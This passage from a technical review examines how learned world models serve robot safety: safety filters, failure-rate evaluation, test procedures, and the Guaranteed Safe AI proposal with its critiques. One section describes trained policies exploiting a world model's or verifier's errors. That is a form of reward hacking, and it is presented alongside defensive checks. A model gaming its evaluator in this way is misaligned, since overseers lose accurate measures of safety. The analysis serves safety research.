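In one simulation, this method succeeded where an ensemble failed. A car drove through a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast as in any training run. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, but the observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. The new filter then steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

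The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also crashed. It adapts its threshold to the gap between the learned safety value and that value's training target. In the paper's own tests, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. But if the value function comes from a wrong world model, the value and its target can match and both be wrong.

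Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, using recorded action sequences in 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both the ensemble filter and the new filter prevented many failures. When the world model received camera images ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented failure in half as many runs as the new one. The new method has to observe an error before it becomes more cautious, so it can't prevent an accident that happens at the first large error.

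### What run-time warnings cannot catch

Neither kind of warning solves the problem of the two carts. Suppose the training data contain many sound and faulty carts and the encoder leaves out the lamp. Both carts are familiar, so the ensemble's networks agree, and the first unusual error comes only when the faulty cart falls. In the maze, disagreement depends only on the latent state and the action, so it is nearly the same for both scenes in a pair.

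Observed errors can reveal a hidden difference if it changes the latent states before the failure, as the slippery floor did. Mootz and colleagues proved that no monitor using only latent states and actions can detect a difference that doesn't affect those states. Engineers therefore have to look for merged situations before deployment.

### A test procedure

The following order starts with tests that need no running robot:

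1. Build paired scenes that differ only in one hazard, and compare their latent states. For hazards that show only briefly, such as the lamp, pair whole histories. If the latent states match, check whether the raw observations differ, to find out whether a new encoder could help.

2. Train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict the safety label from the latent state, and test it on new recordings. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to build into a pair. Report balanced rather than ordinary accuracy. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, the revised version of their wax and rice study, give the colour camera a balanced accuracy of only 0.626 on the wax task, where guessing gives 0.5.

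3. Compute the overlap for each candidate encoder on the same transitions, at several cell sizes. Also count how many hazards of each type the data contain, since a low overlap means nothing for a type that never occurs.

4. Calibrate a threshold for each type of hazard and use the lowest one, because the filter can't tell in advance which type it faces. Each type then has its own bound on misses, usually at the price of more refusals. For δ = 0.02 this takes at least 49 examples of each type. If one cart in 10,000 is faulty, collecting 49 by chance would take about 490,000 carts, so engineers would have to stage the fault.

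5. Run the complete system with its real planner, and record failures by type along with refusals, stops and completed tasks. Start in simulation or with harmless stand-ins for the hazard. Even 150 independent trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 2%, at 95% confidence.

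## How far can a safety decision rest on a learned world model?

Engineers use learned world models to veto single actions while a robot runs, to judge a policy before deploying it, and to support a formal claim that a system is safe. A model that merges two states can be disastrous for one of these decisions even if the same merge is harmless for another. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 support ranking robot policies inside a world model fairly well, but they give little reason to trust the failure rates it predicts.

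| Decision | Merges that do harm | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Veto an action | States in which different actions are safe | Missed hazards if the filter averages over the merged states, needless refusals if it assumes the worst |
| Clear a policy for deployment | States with different risks, if the policy treats them differently or meets them in unusual proportions | Either, though several video models make policies look too successful |
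| Prove a safety claim | States that can fail with states that cannot | Missed hazards if the model omits possible outcomes, failed proofs if it includes them all |

### Vetoing an action

A filter must identify which actions are safe now, but it doesn't need exact risks. Merging the two carts at the ledge is harmless because braking is right for both. But if a model merges a car's state with its mirror image, the filter can't select the right action, because the two states require opposite turns.

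Needless refusals are easier to notice than missed hazards, because operators soon complain about a robot that keeps stopping, while a missed hazard can stay hidden until an accident. The harm from a refusal depends on the fallback action. Braking is usually harmless in a maze, but the camera-only wax filter intervened on time and then left the pan on the hot plate.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 *verifiers*, their term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour. They argue that average accuracy is enough for a verifier that ranks recorded behaviour, but not for one that approves actions at run time. A policy can learn to produce exactly the actions that the verifier wrongly accepts, so even one rare error may damage the robot. Because latent safety filters reuse a model the robot already runs, they add less computation than most verifiers in the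 survey, but they also give a high score to any failure that the model does not recognise.

Each real-robot test of these filters covered one task, such as lifting an open bag, heating wax or throwing a tomato. The evidence that an encoder can omit a visible obstacle comes from one simulated maze, and the fiber-defect estimates come from small networks for a simulated cart and pole.

### Judging a policy before deployment

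To evaluate a policy in a world model, engineers let it act on the model's predictions and count the failures. If the model merges states, this count can be right for one policy and wrong for another. Suppose one cart in 100 has failed brakes, and a warning lamp lights only on those carts. Rides have no time limit, so any cart that starts with failed brakes eventually falls. Policy A starts every ride and loses 1% of carts. Policy B refuses to start when the lamp is lit and loses none. A model that shows the lamp in the first frame but then merges the lit and unlit cases predicts a fall in 1% of started rides under either policy. This is correct for A but too high for B. The model would also predict 1% for a policy that started only the rides with a lit lamp, even though that policy would lose every cart it started.

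*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras will show, given the current images and the robot's planned poses. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks inside the model, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people scored the generated videos. The predicted success rates ranked the eight policies accurately but were lower than the real ones.

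The team also edited the images to add a new background, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, and rebuilt the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most.

The team generated scenes containing hazards to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt these scenes with props, which confirmed the predicted hazards but didn't show how many the model missed. Finding that out would take real trials in scenes where the model predicted no harm.

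Eight seconds is also too short to show slow hazards such as overheating wax. The model had difficulty with contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video an object appeared out of nowhere.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports closer agreement. Its world model predicted the outcomes of six general-purpose policies in the same 90 real sessions, and a language model judged success from the generated videos. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. However, the world model received each session's first observation and the policy's whole action sequence, so the policy never had to react to generated video. If the actions came from the real run, they may also have revealed the outcome, since a second reach for the same cup, for example, probably means the first one missed.

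### Good rankings and wrong failure rates

A model's predicted failure rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. Suppose four policies fail in 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% of real trials, and a model predicts 1%, 0.8%, 0.6% and 0.4%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real rates and rank the policies correctly, but each prediction is only a tenth of the real rate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) states that an evaluator should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its rank, but a key measure it proposes is also a correlation between success rates.

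Several video models overestimate success, which is the dangerous direction for a safety decision. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the older models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions was 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate, so a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed in about 9% of trials. The paper's new model had almost no bias overall and reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7 points is far too large for judging whether a robot causes an accident in 1% of its runs. The true rates came from a conventional simulator, not a real robot.

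*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that tasks were easier in both of its world models than in reality, though with only five real trials per policy and task. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran 20 real trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. Twenty trials can reveal a large difference between policies, but 20 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

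The verifier that judges the generated videos adds its own errors. In one system that Wan and colleagues describe, the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated and recorded videos of the same tasks. They also list two evaluation systems for which nobody had measured the verifier's errors on generated video.

Most of these comparisons measure task success, which is a poor substitute for safety because a robot can deliver a cup and still hit someone on the way. According to Wan and colleagues, policies that complete more tasks are not safer on the benchmarks that check safety separately.

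### Why optimization finds the model's errors

Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 policies in a world model. All of them have a true success rate of 70%, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The policy with the best score will have a predicted success rate of about 86% but a true rate of only 70%, because choosing the best score selects the policy whose success rate the model overestimated most.

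Training a policy inside the model has the same effect with far more candidates. If some way of grasping a cup works in the model but not in reality, training will reinforce it. Cases where the model wrongly rates an action as bad do not offset this, because training steers the policy away from those actions.

Merged states cause a different problem. If a model treats a clear warehouse aisle and a crowded one as the same state, the policy has no reason to avoid the crowded aisle. The model's predictions don't make that aisle look better, but the policy will still take it whenever doing so saves a second.

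An evaluator that ranks ordinary policies well can still fail on a policy trained inside it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an artefact. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training, with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 40 points and the panel's by 10, only a quarter of the gain shows up in the panel's score. They found that researchers have measured this effect carefully for language models but hardly at all for robots.

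### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example a collision risk below one in a million per hour.
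- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They mainly argue that tests can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Any test also assumes that the system will later face similar conditions. They compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

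The proposal grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 means having no world model, and a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model fully. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it omits no possible outcome.

The cart example shows why this condition matters. If the training data come from an operator who lifts every cart off the track in time, a verifier can correctly prove that no cart falls in the model, even though the real cart with failed brakes will fall. A sound abstraction that merges the carts prevents this misleading proof, but it also prevents the verifier from proving that the cart with working brakes is safe.

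### Doubts about the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps also meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

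The formula is useful only if someone can justify a value for ε, and a low average test error doesn't justify one. The argument from dangerous plans is also incomplete, because a plan needs a model that is accurate along one path, while a safety proof needs one that covers every path the system might take. The point about explicit assumptions is stronger if people can read the assumptions, but they can't in a trained video model.

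Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check all of them. This avoids relying on a single forecast, but the set has to be chosen well. If it includes a pedestrian stepping in any direction at any moment, the verifier could hardly ever prove that a car can safely drive past.

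*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in its landing software. They proved nothing about the landing itself, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

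Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions. To predict whether a new virus harms people, for instance, a model would need detailed data about the human body. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that many of the proposed guarantees are much narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

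The other critique is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but argues that the three-part scheme only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort analysing the threats directly. This objection is hard to answer for a learned latent model, because a proof about latent states cannot reveal a hazard that the encoder has dropped.

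### The proposal in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple first directed. The programme set out to show that AI could control physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, but it has moved away from such systems for now.

Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that the programme stopped its machine-learning strand because general AI models had improved faster than expected, so specialised ones no longer seemed worth building. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of applications in physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

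Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof. It prioritises cybersecurity and postpones most work on physical systems until the tools mature. The original plan also sought a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on this less likely.

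The new focus avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world, though none of these documents gives that difficulty as the reason for the change. A program is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs far fewer assumptions about the physical world than a proof about a robot.

### World models built to be verified

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making verification part of training. As the agent learns its world model, it keeps updating an estimate of how far the model's abstraction departs from the real environment. A verifier then reports whether the policy meets the specification in the model and how reliable the model is in the relevant region.

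Delgrange's example is a warehouse robot that learned mainly in the central corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is quick and safe, but its data don't include the forklifts that drive there. An ordinary planner would take the shortcut. In Delgrange's design, the verifier marks the route as uncertified because the data do not cover it, and the robot can collect more data or stay away.

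For unfamiliar surroundings, Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small world model as a program in a formal modelling language. A verifier checks the program and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise the program. People can inspect such a program much more easily than a latent state. But the verifier cannot add anything the program leaves out, such as a forklift.

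The article sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. The error bounds measured for earlier verifiable models were too large to limit a probability. Better coverage would solve only part of the problem, because the encoder can merge sound and faulty carts even in a region that looks well explored.

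### What is known about lost hazards

The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues cites 163 works and assesses whether each result covers only a model's predictions or extends to an agent's behaviour or long-term operation. It finds good evidence that missing state information can impair both predictions and behaviour in the tested environments. Latent states can also use capacity on predictable backgrounds irrelevant to the task.

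There is much less evidence about accidents. The reviewed studies do not establish which latent features represent a physical hazard in ordinary use, or trace any actual harm to an outdated memory in a deployed world model. In many tests on real systems, researchers recorded the final behaviour but not the intermediate predictions, so they cannot tell whether the encoder lost information about the hazard, the planner failed to account for it or the brakes acted too late.

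Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether an error changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. This check is more informative than an average prediction error, but it requires a reference model that represents the hazard correctly.

### What the alternatives leave out

A hand-built simulator contains only the hazards that its designers thought of. If they give every simulated cart working brakes, the simulator will miss brake failures, just as a model without the lamp does. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) point out in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that results from hand-built simulators often correlate poorly with real ones. Their learned model ranked policies correctly, although it too had trouble with realistic contact between objects. The Gemini Robotics Team adds that people and soft objects are hard to simulate by hand, and that making the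 images realistic enough can take months. The advantage of a hand-built simulator is that engineers can read its assumptions and add a missing hazard directly.

Human reviewers understand the purpose of a task better than any automatic score can capture it, but their time is expensive, and Wan and colleagues note that studies rarely report how often reviewers are wrong. Reviewers also depend on what the sensors show, so they too cannot see from colour video that wax is overheating.

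Real trials include every hazard of the test site, even those nobody has thought of. But ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and nobody should run that many with a person's hand next to the gripper. Engineers can use a world model to search thousands of such scenes and pick out a few to rebuild with props. A false alarm then wastes an afternoon's work. A missed hazard leaves the engineers no worse off than before, as long as they do not assume that scenes the model didn't flag are safe.

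Real trials can also correct the failure rate that a model predicts. Wan and colleagues' SureSim method runs a small number of trials both in reality and in simulation, then shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference. Suppose a model predicts a 2% failure rate over 1,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, it predicts two failures, but the real robot fails five times. The difference of three percentage points raises the estimate to 5%. The number of real trials still limits the precision. Even if the predicted and real outcomes had matched in all 100 trials, they could differ in up to about 3% of future trials, at 95% confidence. After retraining the policy, engineers have to repeat the paired trials, because the new policy may visit situations where the model makes different errors.
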